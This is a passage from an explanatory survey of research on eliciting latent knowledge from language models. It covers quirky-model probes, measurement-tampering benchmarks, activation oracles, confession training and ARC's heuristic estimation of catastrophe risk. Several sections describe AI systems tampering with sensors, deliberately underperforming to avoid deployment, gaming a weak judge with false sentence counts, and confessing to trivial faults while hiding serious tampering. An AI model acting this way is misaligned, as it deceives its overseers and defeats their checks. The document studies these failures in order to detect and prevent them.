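Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name is Bob. In one of their 12 datasets, the model has to judge sums. It should accept 25 + 13 = 38 for Alice, but for Bob it should accept a sum only if the first digit of the result is one too high, so it should accept 48 and reject 38. In another, the model has to decide whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere, but Bob's answer depends on whether the city is in the *Eastern* hemisphere, so the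 model should tell Bob that Sydney is in the Northern hemisphere. The researchers trained eight language models on each dataset separately, producing 96 "quirky" models.

The reporters were linear probes like those used in CCS, but most of them trained on correct labels. Write $z_i$ for the model's internal state at one layer, $y_i$ for the correct label, and $\sigma$ for the function that turns a total into a probability. In the standard version, gradient descent chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to reduce

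$$L(w,b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{BCE}\big(\sigma(w\cdot z_i+b),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where BCE (binary cross-entropy) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label.

In the hardest test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset, and evaluated on Bob's hard questions, the hardest quarter. For sums, for instance, difficulty is the size of the smaller number. Alice's easy questions represent the cases people can label reliably.

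Mallen and colleagues point out that with Alice in the prompt, these labels match both the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give. A probe that detects the model's coming answer would therefore do as well in training as one that detects the correct answer, but it would repeat Bob's mistakes in the test. A probe that always followed Bob's rule would do worse in training, because Alice's labels contradict it. The human simulator's counterpart here is a probe that answers as whichever character the prompt names.

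The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. On Bob's hard questions, a probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, which serves as the floor. On Alice's hard questions, a probe trained on correct labels scored 0.87, which serves as the ceiling. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, so the share of the gap it recovered is

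$$\frac{0.79-0.53}{0.87-0.53}\approx0.76,$$

or 75% before rounding. When the training and test questions were of all difficulties, the best method recovered 89%.

| Probe | Training questions | Share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled, comparing both possible answers | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| Labelled, reading the question only | Alice's easy questions | 68% |
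| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | All questions | 15% |

CCS does not need labels, so it could also be trained on Bob's questions, but this made it much worse. It was less accurate overall, but had the advantage of rarely copying the model's output.

Labelled probes sometimes did copy the output, mainly in the later layers of the network. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best layer's probe on the kind of question used in training. A developer can apply this rule without knowing anything about Bob. It has the same rationale as ARC's penalty on late variables, so the breaker can again reply that a different network might compute its output before it represents the truth.

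Probes may work unusually well on quirky models. The models had already learned about cities and sums before the researchers taught them Bob's mistakes, and most of the experiments made only small changes to their weights. With correct labels, a probe could recover 98% of the gap from the internal states on Bob's questions, so those states still contained most of the truth. When the researchers let training change all the weights, the share of the gap that the best probe recovered on Bob's hard questions fell from 76% to 69% (these figures leave out the largest model).

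A linear probe is also a very weak simulator of a human. It can detect a prediction of someone's answer if the network has already computed one, but it cannot carry out the human's inference itself, as ARC's human simulator can. The success of these probes is therefore stronger evidence of what networks represent than of what a larger reporter would learn from the same labels.

Mallen and colleagues also tried a method that only warns that the model's output may be wrong, without finding the right answer. It learns what probe outputs across all the layers normally look like on Alice's easy questions, then flags unusual patterns. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. This may be enough for a developer who can reject a suspicious plan and try another, provided that honest but unfamiliar plans don't look equally unusual.

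### Fake diamonds in real code

One of the four datasets in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the SmartVault. It consists of short Python programs in which a vault begins as a list containing a diamond, and a protector and a robber then run commands. Three measurements check the vault's greatest shine, greatest hardness, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond".

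In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has already rewritten the other two checks to give the values for a diamond. All three measurements then indicate that the diamond is safe. But a computer can look in the list after the program has run, so every case has a correct answer.

The reporter received a *trusted* set $T$ of 5,000 programs, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an *untrusted* set $U$ of 20,000. In 10% of the untrusted programs, every measurement is positive although the diamond is gone. The reporter had access to the measurements $m_i$ in both sets, but not to the truth.

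ARC's baseline, applied to this problem, trains a model $M_\theta$ on the trusted programs $x$ to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim T}\Big[\mathrm{BCE}\big(M_\theta(x),\ \mathbf{1}[\text{all } m_i=1]\big)\Big].$$

A reporter that detects the diamond and one that only predicts the measurements fit these labels equally well. The test separates them by comparing safe diamonds only with perfect fakes. Its score is the probability that a random safe diamond gets a higher rating than a random fake. A perfect predictor of the measurements would rate both as positive and score 0.5, the same as guessing, and so would a human simulator that relied on the measurements. A real predictor may do somewhat better if elaborate fakes lower its confidence.

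To improve on the baseline, Roger and colleagues used failed tampering. If two measurements are positive and the third is negative, something has probably gone wrong, and a person can see this without knowing where the diamond is. Write $U^{i}$ for the untrusted programs with inconsistent measurements, about 3,000 of the 20,000. The researchers first trained a model to predict the measurements, then froze it and trained a probe $g_\phi$ on its internal state $z(x)$ to reduce

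$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim T\cup U^{i}}\Big[\mathrm{BCE}\big(g_\phi(z(x)),\ \mathbf{1}[\text{the measurements agree}]\big)\Big].$$

This loss trains a probe to recognise failed tampering, in the hope that it will also recognise tampering that succeeds. Unlike ARC's regularisers, it uses new labels to choose between probes that fit the existing labels equally well. Anyone can supply these new labels by comparing the measurements.

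The other datasets contain stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors instead of reaching a profit target, texts rewritten according to complicated rules, and computer functions that may pass their tests despite being wrong. The inconsistency probe did best on the stories and clearly beat the simple baselines on the rewritten texts, but in both cases fell well short of a probe trained on the hidden truth. On the diamonds, four methods beat the simple baselines, but the paper contradicts itself about how good they were. According to its discussion of the results, none came close to the ceiling, but according to its summary table, all four did. On the functions, no method did much better than the baselines, and even predicting the measurements was difficult.

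The story results are also a reason for caution about ARC's baseline, because some probes trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate fakes above real successes. These probes had learned some feature that accompanied success in the trusted stories and deception in the others.

Roger and colleagues made two choices that may have made the tests easier. They excluded cases from the diamond test if the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even without the diamond. As a result, a method that detects only tampering can pass as one that detects the diamond. They also used the hidden labels to choose which methods to feature in the main paper, which tends to favour methods that happened to do well on these datasets.

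The breaker can defeat the inconsistency loss with tampering that always fools every sensor, since $U^{i}$ then contains no tampering to learn from. Under ARC's rules, this counterexample is enough to reject the loss. A developer with a lower standard would want to know how often tampering fools only some sensors, and whether these failed attempts resemble successful ones inside the network. Roger and colleagues note that the rewritten texts and the functions never contain strong evidence of a failed attempt, which they consider a serious lack of realism.

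### Reporters that answer in sentences

Each of these probes answers a single fixed question. ARC wanted a reporter that could answer any question in ordinary language, and *LatentQA*, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, comes closer to this. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the method begins with a "control prompt" that gives the target model some attribute, such as a persona or a goal. A commercial language model writes the prompt, along with a question about the attribute and its answer. The researchers record the target model's activations $z$ as it processes the prompt. A second language model then learns to produce the answer $a$ from the activations and the question $q$. As in other supervised training of language models, the loss is

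$$L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k\log P_\theta\big(a_k\mid a_{<k},\,q,\,z\big)\Big],$$

where $a_k$ is the $k$-th word or part of a word in the answer. If the control prompt told the target to talk like a pirate, the correct answer to "How does the assistant talk?" is "Like a pirate".

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used more varied training data. Their oracles also learned to answer yes-or-no questions from seven existing sets of labelled texts, and to reproduce up to 20 words or word parts that came just before or after the recorded activations. Any text can supply examples of this last kind, with no human labels. The oracle receives each activation $v$ through a placeholder in its own prompt. If $h$ is the oracle's internal state at the placeholder, the program replaces it with

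$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

which adds the target's activation, rescaled to the length of $h$. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took about 10 hours on one high-end processor, so the method probably meets ARC's limit on cost.

All the training answers come from the text that the target model processed or from labels for that text. This allows for a reporter, similar to the human simulator, that reconstructs the text from the activations and answers as someone reading it would. Researchers call this *text inversion*.

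Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how well a language model could use text alone to answer questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate activation readers. In one set, the text mentions a country and the question is about its currency. They compared a LatentQA reader, which received only the activations, with an ordinary copy of the same language model, which received only the text. With Llama 3.1, both averaged 64% across six sets of questions. With Ministral, the LatentQA reader averaged 61% and the ordinary copy 68%.

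Li and colleagues then built a reporter that explicitly reconstructs text from activations. They trained one model on 8.8 million passages to do the reconstruction, and had another model answer questions from the reconstructed text.

| Question about | Reads the activations | Reads text reconstructed from them |
|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 79% | 82% |
| The country a food comes from | 45% | 59% |
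| The company that makes a product | 67% | 68% |
| An athlete's sport | 84% | 76% |
| An athlete's position | 66% | 58% |

The reconstructions and the activation reader gave comparable results on most questions, though the activation reader did better on those about athletes. On tests like these, a human simulator scores about as well as a direct translator, so a high score isn't evidence of honest translation. When Li and colleagues gave the target and the reader different knowledge, the reader often made up an answer from its own knowledge.

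### Secrets that are not in the text

To rule out text inversion, researchers can ask about something the text doesn't contain. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to play Taboo, in which it describes a secret word without using it. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data, so the model had to infer it from the descriptions it trained on.

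Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracles the activations of Taboo models and asked for the secret word. They also tested models that follow a coded instruction without revealing it, and models trained on facts about invented people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food. In the last test, the text contained only the person's name. The oracles had never trained on activations from any of these altered models.

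| Planted secret | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo word | 21% | 4% (best earlier method that reads activations) |
| Coded instruction | 59% | 52% (best earlier method that reads activations) |
| Invented biographies, open models | about 14% | about 5% (untrained copy of the model) |
| Invented biographies, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% | similar with every training mixture |

A reader who saw only "My name is Maria Silva" would have to guess what she likes to eat. The oracles did better than the untrained copies, so they seem to have extracted something that isn't in the text. Although their scores are low, this is better evidence of translation than a high score on currencies. But the altered models correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about the biographies, so a developer would have learned far more by asking them directly.

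The simple trick of letting the model continue a message that begins "The secret is…" also works quite well on Taboo models, which are supposed to hide their secrets. On two of the three types of secret, the oracles matched or beat the best methods that, like this one, don't look inside the model.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make text inversion less useful during training. They split a record of the model's step-by-step reasoning in two and had another language model write a question about the later part. They instructed it to make the question hard to answer from the earlier text but plausibly answerable from the activations recorded there. The correct answer is whatever the original model went on to write.

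With this and other changes, the oracle's score on the researchers' new test suite rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, and its answers were less vague. But Bauer and colleagues call the gain in capability marginal and say the oracles still hallucinate often.

Their training data has a weakness similar to that of the quirky models. On these questions, a reporter that translates what the model has worked out scores the same as one that predicts what the model will write. If a model plans to steal the diamond and never mentions this in its reasoning, the second reporter won't mention it either. An instruction to write questions that are hard to answer from the text also doesn't guarantee that a good reader couldn't answer them.

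Developers also need known answers to interpret what an oracle outputs. On a test for flattery, one oracle answered "No" so often that its accuracy was 50%. But the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83, so its scores contained useful information. To turn that difference into a decision, a developer has to choose a threshold, which normally requires some cases with known answers.

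Bauer and colleagues reduced hallucination by asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight attempts agreed. On Taboo words, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the method gave an answer in only 19.4% of cases. Requiring agreement would help less with a human simulator, which could give the same wrong answer every time.

In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence in a secret word. When an auditor could list the possible words in advance, scoring each candidate directly was the most accurate method for all four oracles and the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. An auditor of the SmartVault could list the answers to "Is the diamond still there?", but not every way a future system might tamper with a camera.

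#### Reconstructing an activation from words

Another kind of activation reader needs no questions. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes *natural language autoencoders*, which consist of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other uses the description to predict the activation. Training reduces the difference between the original and predicted activations.

Text inversion is a problem here too. The target model computes its activations from its input, and the model that recreates them starts as a copy of the target. A description that quoted the whole input would therefore contain what the copy needed, without explaining anything the target had inferred. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites evidence that the released autoencoders largely summarise their input and rely heavily on made-up quotations from it. According to *From Correlation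 to Cause*, false claims about the input don't become less common as training continues.

Human readers can check a claim about the input against the text, but they would need another source of truth to check a claim about what the model inferred.

### Rewarding a model for reporting its own misconduct

Developers can also train a model to report on itself. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a separate honest persona within the model, so that the reporter has access to the model's internal state. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model answers a user and is then prompted for a *confession*, in which it lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and mentions any uncertainties or judgement calls.

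Write $x$ for the user's request, $y$ for the model's answer, $x_c$ for the message asking for a confession and $y_c$ for the confession. A separate judge model scores the confession, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_c(y_c\mid x,\,y,\,x_c)\big].$$

The answer has its own reward. The confession's score doesn't affect that reward, so a model that cheats and admits it can collect both.

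The judge assesses the confession from the conversation alone and doesn't need to know whether the model followed its instructions. OpenAI explains that if developers always knew when a model had broken a rule, they could penalise the violation itself. For testing, OpenAI used tasks designed to provoke particular kinds of misconduct, so evaluators would know what to look for.

Averaged over these tests, a version of GPT-5 had a 4.4% probability of breaking its instructions and then failing to confess. This appears to be a share of all responses, not just bad ones. If the model misbehaved in 20% of responses, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misconduct. OpenAI says almost all of these failures came from genuine confusion, such as a mistake the model hadn't noticed. ARC's breaker couldn't use those as counterexamples, because the model in a counterexample has to know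 that its answer is false.

#### Why honesty might earn more

In an experiment with a weak judge, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its real length, and the judge, which was bad at counting, often accepted this. During training, the weak judge scored the answers higher while a stronger evaluator scored them lower. The same weak judge graded the confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

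This partly answers the breaker's question. Training produced the honest report, even though a reporter that simulated the weak judge reading the letter would have claimed that the counts were right, and the judge might well have accepted that claim.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by the difference between finding a fault and checking one. The judge may miss a wrong count by itself but can verify it once the confession points to a particular sentence. Let $p_h$ be the probability that the judge accepts an honest confession, and $p_f$ the probability that it accepts a false claim of good behaviour. A model that maximises its expected reward will confess if

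$$p_h>p_f.$$

A judge that accepts a false claim half the time can still produce honest confessions, as long as it accepts more than half of the honest ones.

A commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues objected that this inequality may reverse in the cases that worried ARC. Suppose a model has subtly tampered with a measurement. The judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it wrong. Then $p_f=0.999$ and $p_h=0.95$, so the model does better by admitting to some trivial faults and leaving out the tampering.

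Replies from the authors' side said that they were exploring ways to give the judge more computing power, and that they were shaping the reward to penalise omissions heavily. The commenter's numbers show how heavy the penalty would need to be. Suppose an accepted confession earns 1, a misunderstood one earns 0, and an omission that the judge notices costs $c$. Confession is the better choice only if

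$$0.95>0.999-0.001c,$$

which requires $c$ to be more than 49. If the judge had no chance at all of noticing, no penalty would be large enough.

The authors' side also argued that a model can't perfectly predict what it will get away with, so honesty is the safer policy. This is plausible for clumsy cheating, and the commenter agreed that confessions would probably help a lot with early, fairly capable systems. But in the faked-footage case, the model has good reason to be confident, because it can predict that the person will see a diamond and won't be able to check any story about transistors.

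Another commenter proposed planting subtle opportunities to cheat in training tasks. Because the developers would know about these opportunities, they could reward the model for reporting cheats that a judge would never have found alone. The honest reporter would score higher than the simulator on those tasks. The commenter who had raised the objection replied that the proposal relies on the model behaving the same way outside the planted tasks, and that a competent schemer might recognise which tasks were planted.

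Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. The model became more likely to list its misconduct as a failure to meet an objective, except in a test for *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly. In that test, the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. After training, it more often admitted to giving wrong answers without saying that it gave them to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard most of these cases as borderline, though an overseer would need to know the motive.

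### How a secret gets into a model

A reporter's score on a test with planted secrets could also depend on how the researchers planted them, even if the secrets stayed the same. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models with 14 hidden behaviours, ranging from flattery to secret political loyalties. The models were also trained not to admit to these behaviours, which made admissions rarer. Models that had learned a behaviour from artificial documents admitted to it more readily than models that had learned it from example conversations.

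Training on a narrow topic can also leave obvious traces in a model's activations, which would make a secret too easy to find. The Taboo models' training data was 90% ordinary chat to limit these traces. Karvonen and colleagues still warn that real training changes a model in many more ways than their experiments did.

Some researchers train a model to have a particular belief about its situation instead of teaching it a secret fact. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers ask an oracle whether a specially trained model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. They ask with the two options in both orders, in case the oracle tends to pick the last one. The known answer is less certain here than with a secret word, because the researchers must be right about how training changed the model's beliefs as well as its behaviour.

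People can also put these planted secrets into words, which matters more for ARC's problem. A Taboo word, a favourite food and a missing diamond are all human concepts, and the target models had learned about them from human writing. The tests therefore barely involve the mismatch between the predictor's concepts and people's. A reporter might translate whatever the model represents in roughly human terms, and answer everything else as a person would. It could find every Taboo word and every missing diamond, and still report that the vault is safe when the theft depends on a fact about transistors that nobody has discovered. Researchers can't plant that theft in a test without first discovering the fact.

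## ARC's attempt to turn catastrophe into a quantity to train against

The approach that most excited ARC in 2021 was to ask *why* a reporter's answers are consistent, which didn't require anyone to discover how a thief had taken the diamond. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11, and both reporters' answers will usually fit this expectation. The direct translator's answers fit because the predictor represents a diamond that stays where it is, while the human simulator's fit because it searches for a story that matches both the footage and people's expectations.

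ARC wanted to train the reporter together with a reason $\rho$ for its consistency, and to penalise bad reasons. In the earlier notation, the loss might be

$$\min_{\theta,\rho}\ \mathbb{E}[\ell_H]+\lambda\,\Omega(\rho).$$

The penalty $\Omega$ might measure the length of the reason, or how much it depends on the reporter rather than on the predictor. But ARC couldn't write $\Omega$ down because it had no definition of a reason, only a rough idea that a reason is a quick way to check something. The slow way to check the expectation about the diamond is to run the whole model on many inputs. A quicker way may exist if one neuron represents "in the room at 10 minutes", another represents "in the room at 11 minutes", and a large weight connects them.

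ARC has worked on defining such reasons ever since, and its current plan does include a loss.

### Estimates that can be revised

A proof would be the most convincing explanation, but ARC thinks proof is too strict a standard for neural networks, according to Jacob Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024). ARC wants a weaker kind of explanation that computers can still find and use automatically. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the problem, and Filan discussed the paper with Xu in a 2023 interview. A *heuristic argument* estimates a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

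ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a small example. A circuit outputs 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are also both 1. Each input is 1 half the time, so each pair is 1 a quarter of the time. If the pairs were independent, the circuit would output 1 with probability $\tfrac14\times\tfrac14=\tfrac1{16}$. But both pairs contain $x_2$, and accounting for this corrects the estimate to $\tfrac18$, which is the true value. The first argument was a reasonable estimate that a better argument improved, rather than a failed proof.

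ARC conjectures that this always works. If a heuristic estimate is badly wrong, some structure explains the error, and someone could add it to the argument. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle.

Heuristic arguments could also supply an objective to optimize, which the ELK game lacks. According to ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, if researchers had a formal definition of an explanation and a program to verify one, finding explanations would be "a search problem with an easy-to-compute objective". They don't have the definition yet. Hilton mentions a candidate measure of an explanation's quality, *surprise accounting*, but says it is informal and missing many details.

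### Looking safe for an unusual reason

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano applied these explanations to the vault. On ordinary days, the camera shows a diamond because there is a diamond in front of it. If a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera, the footage looks the same but has a different cause. Mechanistic anomaly detection would involve finding an explanation for why the footage usually shows a diamond, then flagging any case the explanation doesn't cover.

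An anomaly detector only has to detect that the usual explanation has failed, without translating the predictor's concepts or answering questions. It might therefore flag a theft that depends on an unknown fact about transistors. It is meant to detect an unusual cause even if the probe outputs look normal, unlike Mallen and colleagues' warning method, which looked for unusual patterns in those outputs.

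Nobody has worked out how to do this. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher's own view of the plan, reports that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC has mostly set anomaly detection aside while it works on explaining why models get a low loss.

### Catastrophe as an expected value

ARC's current plan begins with a *catastrophe detector* $C$, which outputs 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. It might be a team of AI models that investigates each output slowly and carefully. If $M_\theta(x)$ is what the model does on input $x$, and $D$ is the distribution of inputs, the probability of catastrophe is

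$$P(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[C(M_\theta(x))\big].$$

The developers want to make $P(\theta)$ small. They can also search for a distribution $D$ that makes it large, as in adversarial training. *A Mike's-Eye View* describes the plan in roughly these steps:

1. Monitor training to detect structure as it appears in the model's weights.
2. Turn this structure into advice for a program that estimates the model's behaviour.
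3. Use the program, together with a description of the inputs, to estimate $P(\theta)$.
4. Adjust $\theta$ to reduce the estimate.

People wouldn't need to understand the advice. ARC expects that it could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible.

#### Why sampling misses rare failures

The usual way to estimate $P(\theta)$ is to run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophes. Suppose that a model fails on one input in a billion and the developers test it on a million. The chance that they see no failure is

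$$(1-10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.999.$$

Suppose a model fails catastrophically on one input in a billion, and its developers estimate that rate by testing a million random inputs. In about 999 of 1,000 such tests, they would find no failures, so the estimate would be zero and gradient descent would have nothing to reduce. In the remaining test, the estimate would be at least one in a million, which is at least a thousand times too high. If the developers ran the model on ten billion inputs, they should expect about ten catastrophes. To estimate the failure rate with a typical error of 10%, they would need about 100 billion samples.

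Knowing the model's structure could make the probability of catastrophe much easier to estimate. ARC imagines a detector that outputs 1 only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's structure implies that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}$. Sampling catastrophes directly would take about $10^{18}$ runs, while ARC says that estimating the conditions separately would take about three million. Three million is optimistic, because a million samples have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million event, but even thirty million would be far fewer than $10^{18}$.

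Developers could also search for inputs that cause the failure, but they might not find them. A model might misbehave only when its input contains the factors of a particular enormous number, and nobody may know how to compute those factors. Developers could use a heuristic argument to assign a probability to the trigger without finding it.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture that estimates based on structure can always do at least as well as sampling. In its average-case form, it concerns networks with random weights. Let $M_\theta(x)$ now be the number to average, so that it includes the detector if there is one. The principle holds that for every architecture there is an estimator $G$ such that, for every tolerance $\varepsilon$,

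$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\big(G(\theta,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}_x(M_\theta(x))\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average squared error from sampling $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs. The estimator is allowed to take about as long as running the network that many times. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, it has to match the accuracy of a million samples in roughly the time of a million runs.

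The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, a term ARC doesn't formally define. Roughly, this means it can't extrapolate from behaviour it has checked to behaviour it hasn't. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs and a simple heuristic argument suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator checks 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator corrects its estimate only for the 100 inputs it checked, so it returns about 0.0001, unless it is also given an argument for why the other outputs should be 1.

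Mechanistic estimates are meant to deal with deception. A model that behaves well whenever it is tested will look safe to anyone who generalises from tests. A mechanistic estimate has to be based instead on how the model produces its behaviour.

Matching sampling is not enough for rare catastrophes, because the principle measures squared error. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that for a very rare event, a guess of zero already has a tiny squared error. In the one-in-a-billion case, a million samples give an expected squared error of about $10^{-15}$. Always guessing zero gives $10^{-18}$, which is a thousand times smaller, but that guess is useless for training. The principle rules it out only at budgets of more than about a billion samples. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling in every case will far outperform it on highly structured models, such as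 trained networks.

### Networks with random weights

The best evidence so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple neural network in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers gave the networks random weights, as developers do before training, and estimated their average output on inputs from a normal distribution.

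For one neuron this is easy. If the input to a ReLU is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.399$. An average of 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006, while the formula needs no samples.

A neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs. In a wide network the total is close to normal, so nearly the same formula works again. The algorithm, *cumulant propagation*, passes a summary of the distribution, made up of *cumulants*, from one layer to the next. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order $K$ in a network of width $n$, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$. With $K=3$, doubling the width of an already wide network cuts the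 error to about an eighth.

Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough $\varepsilon$, their best algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, while sampling takes $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. The table compares their results for methods that use similar numbers of arithmetic operations.

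| Test | Compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| Average output, 2 hidden layers, width 256 | About 1,000 times better |
| Average output, 4 hidden layers, width 256 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| Average output, 8 hidden layers, width 256 | Worse at the highest order tested ($K=4$) |
| Training a small network to imitate a random one | Slightly less efficient |

For rare events, the researchers estimated the probability that a value inside the network exceeds 3, using roughly the computation needed for 5,695 samples. The estimates had a relative error below 30% even at probabilities around one in 570,000, where that many samples would almost always miss the event. The method beat every other one tested down to probabilities of about one in 50 million. A one-in-a-billion failure would still have been too rare for it to estimate well with this much computation.

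ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the algorithms are often slower than sampling in wall-clock time, because nobody has optimised them for real hardware. ARC has also matched sampling on other random problems, including random logical formulas, as *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes.

These networks are untrained, and a value above 3 has no particular meaning. The result shows that a program can estimate the probability of a rare event from a particular network's weights, without waiting for the event to occur, but it doesn't show that this is possible for trained networks.

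### A loss computed from the weights

If developers had a good estimate $\hat P(\theta)$ for a trained model, they could add it to the ordinary loss and minimise

$$L(\theta)+\mu\,\hat P(\theta),$$

where $\mu$ sets how much catastrophe matters. This would be a training loss in the full sense. A program could calculate it, and it would change smoothly with the weights. In the example with three conditions, making one of them half as likely would halve the estimate, from $10^{-18}$ to $5\times10^{-19}$. Gradient descent could follow that slope, while a sampling test would report zero before and after.

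In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who has come back to run ARC, says it plans to use predictions of how a model will generalise "to define a better loss function". In a comment under the post, he contrasts this with optimising a loss on the training distribution and then adjusting the architecture or regulariser in the hope that the model behaves well elsewhere. ARC's 2021 regularisers followed that older approach. ARC now wants the loss itself to measure behaviour in situations that developers can't sample.

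Christiano uses chess to explain how such a loss could catch deception without defining it. Suppose a chess program plays badly on purpose in certain positions. The estimator would have to give the program a lower chance of winning in those positions, because trying is part of what makes the program win, even though the estimator would never output "the program isn't trying". Developers could then train the program to raise the estimate.

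Hilton says ARC still develops its ideas with the builder-breaker game. ARC now uses the game to test proposed estimators and plans, while the estimator produces the number that training would reduce.

### Estimating a trained network

ARC compares its result on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, updating the estimate as training changes the weights, is still missing. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their high-order cumulants are small enough to ignore. Training can make a few of them important, and the algorithm would then need advice about which to track.

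ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, in which an "explaining" program monitors training and builds up the advice as it goes. This program may take about as long to run as training, so the total compute would roughly double. ARC considers that a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

Watching training may also be necessary because a model's weights might hide a plan too well for any estimator to find it by reading the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View* expresses the hope that the plan's parts would be visible while training was putting them in place. Each time the model learned a new fact, that fact would also be added to the advice, so the estimator would have all the information the model had.

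The estimator has to stay accurate on models trained to lower its estimate. Suppose 1,000 candidate models each cause a catastrophe once in a million runs, and the estimator gets the rate right for 999 of them but returns zero for the other. Its average error is tiny, but a developer who picks the model with the lowest estimate will pick the one it gets wrong. Gradient descent searches far more than 1,000 models. A guarantee that averages over random weights doesn't cover weights chosen because their estimate is low, so the advice must also describe how this selection affects the model.

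So far, ARC has only partial results for trained networks. In 2025 it reported progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second layer of weights. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, serves as a test for explanations. Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC couldn't yet fully explain even the simplest networks and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. A commenter claimed in reply to have calculated the exact accuracy of several of the models from their weights, but the code is private.

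ARC has tried rougher methods on small language models. Hilton reports that in 2024 a method inspired by heuristic explanations estimated the probabilities of rare outputs better than sampling did. It did not beat methods that search for inputs likely to produce those outputs.

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi writes that he worked at ARC for a little over a year and became sceptical. One of his concerns is *capacity allocation*. It isn't feasible to explain everything a large model does, so the search for explanations needs its own loss to direct effort towards whatever matters for catastrophe. Matolcsi thinks this is crucial for explaining anything interesting, but also extremely hard, and says nobody knows how to do it.

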